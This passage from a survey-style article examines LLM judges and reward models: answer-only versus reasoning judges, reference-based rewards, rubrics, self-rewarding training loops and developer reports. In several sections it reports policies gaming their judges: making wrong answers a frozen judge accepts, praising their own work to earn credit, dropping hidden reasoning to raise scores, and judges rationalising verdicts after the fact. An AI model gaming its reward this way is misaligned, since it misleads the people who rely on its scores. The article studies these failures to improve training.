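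Each judge then guided a policy through online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs of stories and the judge labels them. The reference judge compared the resulting stories, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak. Its average lead was 126 points, which in chess means winning about two games in three. Policies with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those with answer-only judges. Even among reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

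The judges' weights were frozen, so the judges passed the independence test. But the policy's stories drifted from the human-written ones the judges were trained on, so the judges' accuracy on the human-written stories may have been a poor measure of their accuracy on the policy's.

The advantage of answer-only judges is less certain than the gap between the two measures. The reference judge is itself an answer-only model from the same family, so it may favor the same kinds of stories, and the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the one from answer-only training in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance. In one setting, 94% of the highly rated stories opened with the same line.

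### Two rewards from one set of weights

A model that can both write and judge answers supplies two rewards: the probability of a response, $p(y \mid x)$, and the probability of approving it, $p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, q)$. On the bread prompt, the reference model wrote "No", "Yes, briefly" and "Yes, sliced" with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When asked to judge these answers, the same model might approve them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, which would reverse their ranking.

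This would not be a contradiction, because the two probabilities are predictions about different texts. People often repeat a popular misconception, and people who comment on it often call it wrong. A model that predicts both kinds of text well will assign a high probability to the misconception and a low probability to approval of it.

The two rewards differ in practice, as the comparison on the hard subset of RM-Bench showed. Having the model reason before it judges yields a third reward. Mahan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback without any further training. It picked the better response 52.25% of the time when they asked for an immediate choice, and 67.75% of the time when it reasoned first and they took a vote over 32 samples. The model already had the relevant knowledge but barely used it when choosing immediately.

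The information test is harder to apply to a prompted judge. The judge has only the information in its weights, but training a policy on its verdicts can still correct an error that training on log-probabilities would make more frequent. If the judge's weights are also being trained, its verdicts may change during training.

### Closeness to a target policy

A developer can also describe a task by example. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the identity behind DPO and concludes that a reward model can measure how far a policy is from a target policy. Its model, POLAR, takes a prompt and two responses and returns a higher number the more the responses seem to come from the same policy.

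POLAR's pretraining needs no human labels. The researchers sample responses from a large pool of language models. For each prompt $x$, they take two responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ from one model and a response $b$ from another, and minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big).$$

They then fine-tune POLAR on sets of three responses that people have ranked. The best response serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst is. During reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a reference response, and POLAR gives the policy's response a higher reward the closer it is to that reference.

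A POLAR model with 7 billion parameters reached 81.0% accuracy on science and math preferences and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 54.8% and 57.9% for the best earlier reward models. Training with POLAR rewards raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.36% to 56.33%. Some of POLAR's advantage in accuracy may come from the reference response, which conventional reward models don't normally receive.

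The argument from the log-ratio to closeness is loose, however, because a log-ratio is highest for the responses whose probability training raised most, while closeness is highest for a copy of the reference. POLAR's reward may therefore give a lower score to a response that improves on the reference, because it is different. The human rankings help by teaching the model which differences matter, but each new prompt still needs a new reference, so the description covers only tasks for which somebody already has a good answer.

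### Are written criteria portable?

Written criteria seem to avoid this limitation. They are short, people can read and edit them, and a developer can give any judge the same text. This makes them look like Ng and Russell's "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition. If the criteria contain the task description, changing only the judge should matter little.

Liu and colleagues ran a small experiment that varied both the principles and the model that applied them. GPT-4o wrote principles for each pair of responses in two benchmarks, and the researchers kept those that had led it to the right verdict. They then gave these principles to GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B. The table shows percentage accuracy on Chat Hard, the difficult conversations in RewardBench, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

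| Principles | GPT-4o, Chat Hard | Gemma, Chat Hard | GPT-4o, IFEval | Gemma, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 59.1 | 56.0 | 56.1 |
| Judge's own | 75.9 | 64.0 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Selected | 77.8 | 68.0 | 57.5 | 57.3 |

On Chat Hard, sharing the principles narrowed the gap between the judges from 17.0 to 9.8 points. Some of GPT-4o's skill could therefore be passed on as text, but more than half of the gap remained. On IFEval there was no initial gap. The experiment probably overstates how much the principles help, because the researchers selected them using the right answers to the same pairs. A principle chosen this way can give away the answer, which is impossible for one written in advance.

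#### Right verdicts with unreliable reasons

Portability also requires that the judge use its criteria. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines judges that write a list of criteria, compare two responses on each and then name a winner. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the right winner, the accuracy of that final choice rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but the accuracy of the verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.62% to 54.28%.

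Chen and colleagues suspect that such a judge picks the winner from superficial cues like length or style, then writes criteria that fit its choice. If so, giving those criteria to another judge would not pass on the cues that decided the outcome.

The remedy uses a second, frozen model that is given one criterion at a time and never the final choice. The judge earns extra reward when its verdict on a criterion matches the frozen model's, and also learns from high-quality reference criteria during training. Accuracy rose to 65.75% on single criteria and 76.68% on picking the winner, and DPO with the improved judge's choices produced better policies. Single-criterion accuracy is measured imperfectly because a language model converted people's written feedback into the reference verdicts.

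#### Judging research proposals

Tasks where even experts struggle to apply written criteria are a harder test of those criteria. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers to score model-written proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5, using a written rubric. From these scores they built a benchmark of 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferred. They gave the same rubric to the models they tested.

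When the models all used the same rubric, their agreement with the researchers' labels ranged from about 41% to 60%, with Anthropic's Fable 5 the highest. Adding the rubric raised agreement from 46% to 60% for Fable 5 and from 40% to 55% for Opus 4.8, but only from 46% to 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rubric that helps one judge a lot may therefore do little for another. Each figure has a margin of about 10 points either way, so the order of the models is uncertain.

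Baig and colleagues estimate 77% agreement for human researchers. They had to simulate some of these comparisons by drawing each proposal's score from a researcher who had not discussed it with the person who gave the label. Agreement was 83% when another researcher had scored both proposals, but that was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs.

People using the rubric agreed on only 53% of proposal pairs when they first scored the proposals alone. After they discussed their differences in twos, agreement reached 68% among judgments made with strong confidence. Requiring a clear gap in scores raised it further. About 21% of the disagreements arose because people weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which a more detailed rubric could settle. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize. A list of criteria can't settle those,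 because they depend on knowing or guessing how the world works.

The task description is therefore partly in the criteria, which state what counts, and partly in the judge, whose knowledge is needed to tell whether a response meets them. Giving the criteria to a new judge doesn't transfer that knowledge, and the new judge may not apply all the criteria. The rubric told readers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but when both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied on this in 42% of cases. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

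Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. But the labels are expert opinions, and the benchmark does not check which proposals would have worked. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores a related skill by results. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, another program runs them, and the measure is how little computing the model needs to reach an expert's score. The benchmark has eight tasks, and the best expert attempt at each is the baseline. Designing experiments is different from judging proposals, but in this kind of test a model can disagree with experts and turn out to be right.

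## Training runs in which the judge and the policy share a model

If a language model grades its own answers, faults in the answers and the grades may have the same cause. Training can then make both worse together, and the judge fails the independence test. How likely this is depends partly on how much the judge and the policy have in common.

### Three degrees of sharing

The judge and the policy can have the same weights at every step. One network writes the answers and grades them, so every update changes both the judge and the policy. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), the model that solves the problems also writes the criteria for judging the reasoning.

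A developer can instead start the judge and the policy from the same model and train them separately, or train only the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a setup in which the policy starts as Qwen3.5-9B and a frozen copy of the same model decides whether the policy's answers are correct.

Models from the same family, such as a small and a large Qwen model, share less than a judge and policy that use the same model. Their weights differ, but they come from the same developer and probably learned from much of the same data.

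A frozen copy or a frozen relative passes the independence test, whatever blind spots it shares with the policy.

### One loop, step by step

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known training loop in which one model is both policy and judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The resulting model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer three times, out of 5, against a list of criteria. The researchers averaged the grades, paired the highest- and lowest-graded answers to each prompt, and used DPO on these preference pairs to produce a second model. This second model wrote and graded answers to a new set of prompts, and the researchers used its grades to form the pairs for training a third.

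Suppose the first model gives "Yes, briefly" a 4 and "Yes, sliced" a 3 on the bread prompt, the reverse of what people prefer. DPO makes "Yes, briefly" more probable, so the policy learns the judge's mistake. The updated model may grade "Yes, briefly" higher, lower or the same in the next round, and finding out which requires an experiment. This is because a judge's grade, unlike an implicit reward, does not automatically rise with the answer's probability, and the DPO pairs contain no verdicts.

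In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the judge's agreement with human rankings of human-written answers rose from 78.7% for the first model to 80.4% for the second and 81.7% for the third. The models' win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 also rose, from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers suggest that a model that follows instructions better also judges better, because judging is itself an instruction-following task.

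The agreement figures come from a fixed set of human answers, but during training the model grades its own. The average answer also more than doubled in length, which may have raised the win rates, since GPT-4 judged them. The researchers' own blind comparison on 50 prompts gave results in the same direction as the win rates. Training also relied on other models, since a separate model wrote the new prompts and Claude 2 helped decide when to stop each round.

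### Why the gains level off

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the loop with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added a rule that favors the shorter of two similarly graded answers. The length-corrected win rate rose from 25.5% to 34.9% in three rounds, but a fourth round added only 0.6 points. The judge hardly improved. On pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, it agreed with GPT-4 56.5% of the time after the first round and 53.0% after the fourth. When the judge picked the best and worst of seven answers itself, its agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 61.7% before the loop began to 64.4% after the fourth round.

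The researchers then gave the same model a third role, comparing two of its own verdicts on an answer, and trained it on the verdicts it preferred. This raised the final win rate to 39.4%. Because the judge was training itself, its bias toward higher grades also grew. When two verdicts gave different grades, the model preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the model's judging only in the first two of the four rounds.

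After one round, the win rate was 24.6% when a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters chose the pairs, lower than the 27.9% when the model chose its own. The researchers suspect that the separate reward model favored long answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, attribute the plateau to the answers rather than the judge. As a model improves, its worst answer to a prompt becomes more like its best one. GPT-4o-mini graded the chosen and rejected answers in a self-rewarding run, and the gap between their scores shrank ninefold over the rounds. When the two answers are nearly the same, the DPO update almost cancels out.

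Their remedy takes many of the rejected answers from the original model, which has not improved. After four rounds, this raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 19.7% to 29.1% with the model still judging itself, so bad judging was evidently not the only limit. When the researchers replaced the self-judge with outside judges, one with 6 billion parameters did about as well and one with 13 billion did better. The judge's quality therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it shared the policy's weights.

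*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. The model may still improve, because grading can bring out knowledge it fails to use when it writes, but the gains should stop once its answers reflect that knowledge. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds. Their reward is the model's own log-probability, though, so the theorem describes sharpening, not grading by a judge.

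A closed loop can also make a model worse. Self-consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with its own other answers to the same problem. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this at first works about as well as training on known answers, but later the model favors consistency over correctness and its performance may collapse. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a process reward model picked the best of 32 sampled solutions to each problem. Self-consistency training lowered the accuracy of these picks from 60.3% to 52.6%, with a decline in all six runs. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes such collapses to rewards that the policy produces, and reports fewer collapses when the reward does not come from the current policy.

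### Learning to judge before learning to solve

Sharing weights can also help, because judging and solving draw on some of the same knowledge. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B in two stages on math problems with known answers. For the first 145 steps, the model judged finished solutions and earned a reward when its verdict matched the known answer. For the next 105 steps, the same model solved problems and earned a reward for correct answers. A control run spent all 250 steps on solving. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five math benchmarks and five others, and the average length of the math responses.

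| Training | Math | Other tasks | Math length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 74.5 | 22,600 |
| Solving only | 76.1 | 73.7 | 23,400 |
| Judging only | 75.9 | 77.8 | 22,400 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8 | 78.1 | 14,800 |
| Both mixed, then solving | 79.7 | 75.0 | 16,400 |

In math, training on judging first added 3.7 points over training on solving alone and shortened responses by more than a third. Mixing the two tasks at first did equally well in math but worse on the other benchmarks. Outside math, almost all of the gain came from learning to judge.

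Part of the advantage may come from the data. Half of the solutions sampled for the judging stage came from another model, MiMo-7B, so the judge-first run learned from text that the control never saw. More importantly, the reward in both stages comes from known answers, never from the judge. The experiment shows that learning to judge solutions can help a model solve problems, but it doesn't test whether a judge remains reliable while a policy trains against it.

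### Frozen judges

A policy can still learn to exploit the errors of a frozen judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3-4B model answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the reference answers, and was trained on those judgments with DPO. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

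A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 89% of the policy's wrong answers after training, up from 65% before. The copy's weights did not change, so this increase did not come from the judge becoming more lenient. The policy had learned to make mistakes that the original judge missed. Other judges that took no part in the training also missed many of them. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

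| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |

The increase was largest for the Qwen judges, as one would expect if related models share blind spots. This is only weak evidence that model family matters, because the other families had one judge each and Gemma already accepted most wrong answers at the start.

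The size of the failure depends heavily on how often the policy is right. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, the acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

$$(1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a.$$

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy near 20% by using an answer format that suppressed written reasoning. The gap could therefore reach about 79 points, and it reached 73.5. When the policy could reason, it was right 84% of the time, which left the judge few wrong answers to accept. The limit was then 16 points, and the gap was about 9.

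The same weights could also provide a much better reward. When Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before considering the policy's, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Using these verdicts as the reward prevented the problem throughout training. The improvement here depended on the judge forming its verdict independently of the proposed answer, not on whose weights it used. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem, which this one did about 93% of the time even where the policy had failed. It also needs a final answer to compare, which an essay doesn't have.

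In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used frozen judges from the start. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies against judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, in twelve pairings. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all eleven pairings for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems never improved by more than four percentage points. In a control that used known answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy had no clear gain in the control either, so its flat accuracy cannot be attributed to the judges.

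The judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were misled less by the end. When the smaller policy was trained with each of three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge ended up accepting 47% of wrong answers, the Llama judge 76% and the OLMo judge 89%. The Qwen judge belongs to the same family as the policy, but it was also the most accurate of the three at the start, and any harm from sharing a family was too small to outweigh that advantage.

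### What a reward model takes from its base model

A reward model with its own weights still inherits some biases from the language model it started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, January 2026) compared ten open reward models. Those built on Llama tended to prefer words associated with agency (achievement and control), while those built on Gemma tended to prefer words associated with communion (warmth and relationships). The difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on the same preferences in the same way, and they traced it to the log-probabilities of the underlying language models. Some of a language model's endogenous reward therefore seems to survive in an explicit reward model built on it.

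Judges also tend to favor models similar to themselves, according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favored them. A judge may prefer its own text because that text is better, so a test for bias also needs human ratings. Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' ratings with human ones in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* and found that judges overrated text that was predictable to them, whether or not they had written it. This would explain why the bias extends to similar models, and it would also bring a judge's grades closer to its own log-probabilities.

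A reward model can nevertheless be more useful when it shares a base model with the policy. In *RewardBench 2*, from 2025, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained policies with a range of reward models. A high benchmark score predicted good results when the reward model only had to pick the best of several samples. A high score was not enough in reinforcement learning, where reward models built on a different base model from the policy's often trained it poorly. The researchers advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of simply downloading the reward model.

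Another 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, gives a reason why the best reward model depends on the policy. Training is slow when a policy's responses all get nearly the same score. Different policies write different responses, so the same reward model can give varied scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

For example, suppose that on the bread prompt, reward model A gives "No" a score of 0 and both "Yes" answers a score of 1, while reward model B gives "Yes, sliced" a 1 and the other two answers a 0. If a policy gives "No", "Yes, briefly" and "Yes, sliced" probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the variance of its scores is 0.25 under A but only about 0.01 under B, so it can learn quickly from A and hardly at all from B. For a policy with probabilities of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49, the two variances are reversed, so it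 can learn faster from B.

Both reward models in this example are frozen and have fixed errors, so they pass the independence test. Which one is better for training still depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one, and that different policies can need different reward models.

### Developers' reports

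Several developers have trained large models using judges related to the policy. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a critic taken from the same model as the policy, which compares the policy's answers using written criteria. The developers keep updating the critic on problems with checkable answers, hoping that better judgment there will carry over to tasks without checkable answers.

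DeepSeek combined the judge and the policy in DeepSeekMath-V2, a model released in November 2025 that writes mathematical proofs. The developers trained a verifier on proofs that human experts had graded, then used it to reward a model that writes proofs. They also rewarded the proof writer for grading its own work accurately. As the proofs became harder to check, they ran the verifier many times on each one and combined the results into new training labels. In the last rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result.

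These successes show that a policy can perform very well when its judge is a related model. They don't show whether a separate judge would have done better, or how much of the improvement came from the judge, because the developers' choices of data, starting model and amount of training may also have contributed. Isolating the effect of sharing would take several runs that differ only in the judge. One run would use the policy's current weights as the judge, another a frozen copy, and a third an equally accurate judge from an unrelated family. A fourth run, with outputs scored against known answers, would show how much the policy could have gained.

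#### A judge from a different family

An October 2026 report from the company Gnani.AI gives a reason not to blame every failure on the judge and the policy sharing a model. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) built a model for English and eight Indian languages from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. In an unreleased experiment, they trained a version of it against a judge built on Gemma 4, so the judge and the policy had different developers and different weights.

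The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a judge about nine times its size. Training against it raised the policy's score by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. But on translation into English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, because the policy often copied the original text. On questions that call for a short phrase from a passage, scores fell by 24 to 38 points, mostly because the policy now put the phrase in a sentence.

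In a separate trial, the researchers added a bonus for the shortest written reasoning. The judge could not see the reasoning, whose average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores improved. The researchers then replaced the bonus with a penalty only for reasoning above a generous limit.

Raj and colleagues repaired the damage with on-policy distillation, using the model from before judge training as the teacher. This recovered 81% of the lost performance and kept many of the gains, even though the training prompts included no translation or questions about passages. The old policy evidently still contained parts of the task description that the new reward lacked, such as when to answer with a bare phrase. Moving the weights further in the direction of judge training lowered the question-answering scores even more.

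The judge in this report was trained on preferences labeled by another language model, and the researchers never checked it against human preferences in Indian languages. They also ran no comparison with a judge built on the policy's own base model, so the report cannot show whether such a judge would have caused more or less damage.

#### Keeping a second score

Developers can detect some of these failures by recording a second verdict that doesn't affect training. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer, using a reward model to judge every attempt and a set of fixed rules to check separately whether the agent had completed the task. With one reward model, the pass rate rose over 75 training steps by 30.1 points by its own verdicts, but by only 5.1 according to the rules. With SeekJudge, the reward model that the paper introduces, the increases were 13.7 and 9.5 points. Someone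 who compared only the judges' scores would have chosen the first reward model, which produced the smaller gain under the rules.

### Do outside anchors restore independence?

One response to all these failures is that training needs an external signal, such as checkable answers or human labels. The controls by Zhou and Wang support this. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with known answers, the judge's acceptance rate no longer rose, and accuracy improved by about three points. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent, reports that the policy learned to earn credit by praising its own work. One countermeasure was to base part of the reward on a rule-based check that the judge could not influence.

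An anchor works only if it actually shapes the updates, however. Raj and colleagues tried giving 30% of their prompts to automatic checkers and leaving the rest to the judge. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the training method learned only from differences among them. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all 16 answers get the same mark is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}.$$

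This probability is about 44% for a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time, and almost zero for one it solves half the time. Many of the checkable problems were too easy or too hard, so training discarded 35 to 49% of their groups but none of the groups scored by the judge. The planned 70:30 mixture became roughly 80:20, and the researchers stopped the run after 30 steps. Using problems of medium difficulty would have prevented most of these discards.

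Training can collapse even when the policy cannot influence the reward. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned competitive programming with a simple reinforcement learning method. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. That was a single run, but shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes had the same pattern. Because the reward was checkable, the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that the training process can cause a collapse without any fault in the reward model. Some collapses in self-judged training may therefore not be caused by the judge.

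Human labels have a different weakness, which is that they cover a fixed set of answers. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last into the later rounds. The researchers suspect that the model's answers had drifted too far from the human-written ones. Collecting new labels as the policy changes would help, but it would require the human work that self-judging is supposed to save. DeepSeek's automatic labels avoid that work, but they come from the verifier they are meant to improve. The survey calls it an open question whether training verifiers in this way avoids the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

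Even a fully checkable reward covers only what it checks. Gnani.AI trained its released model on four kinds of checkable task, without a judge. The model improved in mathematics, science and following instructions, but the rewards didn't require answers in the language of the question. On questions about passages in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. A second version, trained with an added reward for using the requested language, did much better on these questions. But it learned to make only one tool call at a time, even when a request needed two at once, because its training environment had always returned a result after each call.
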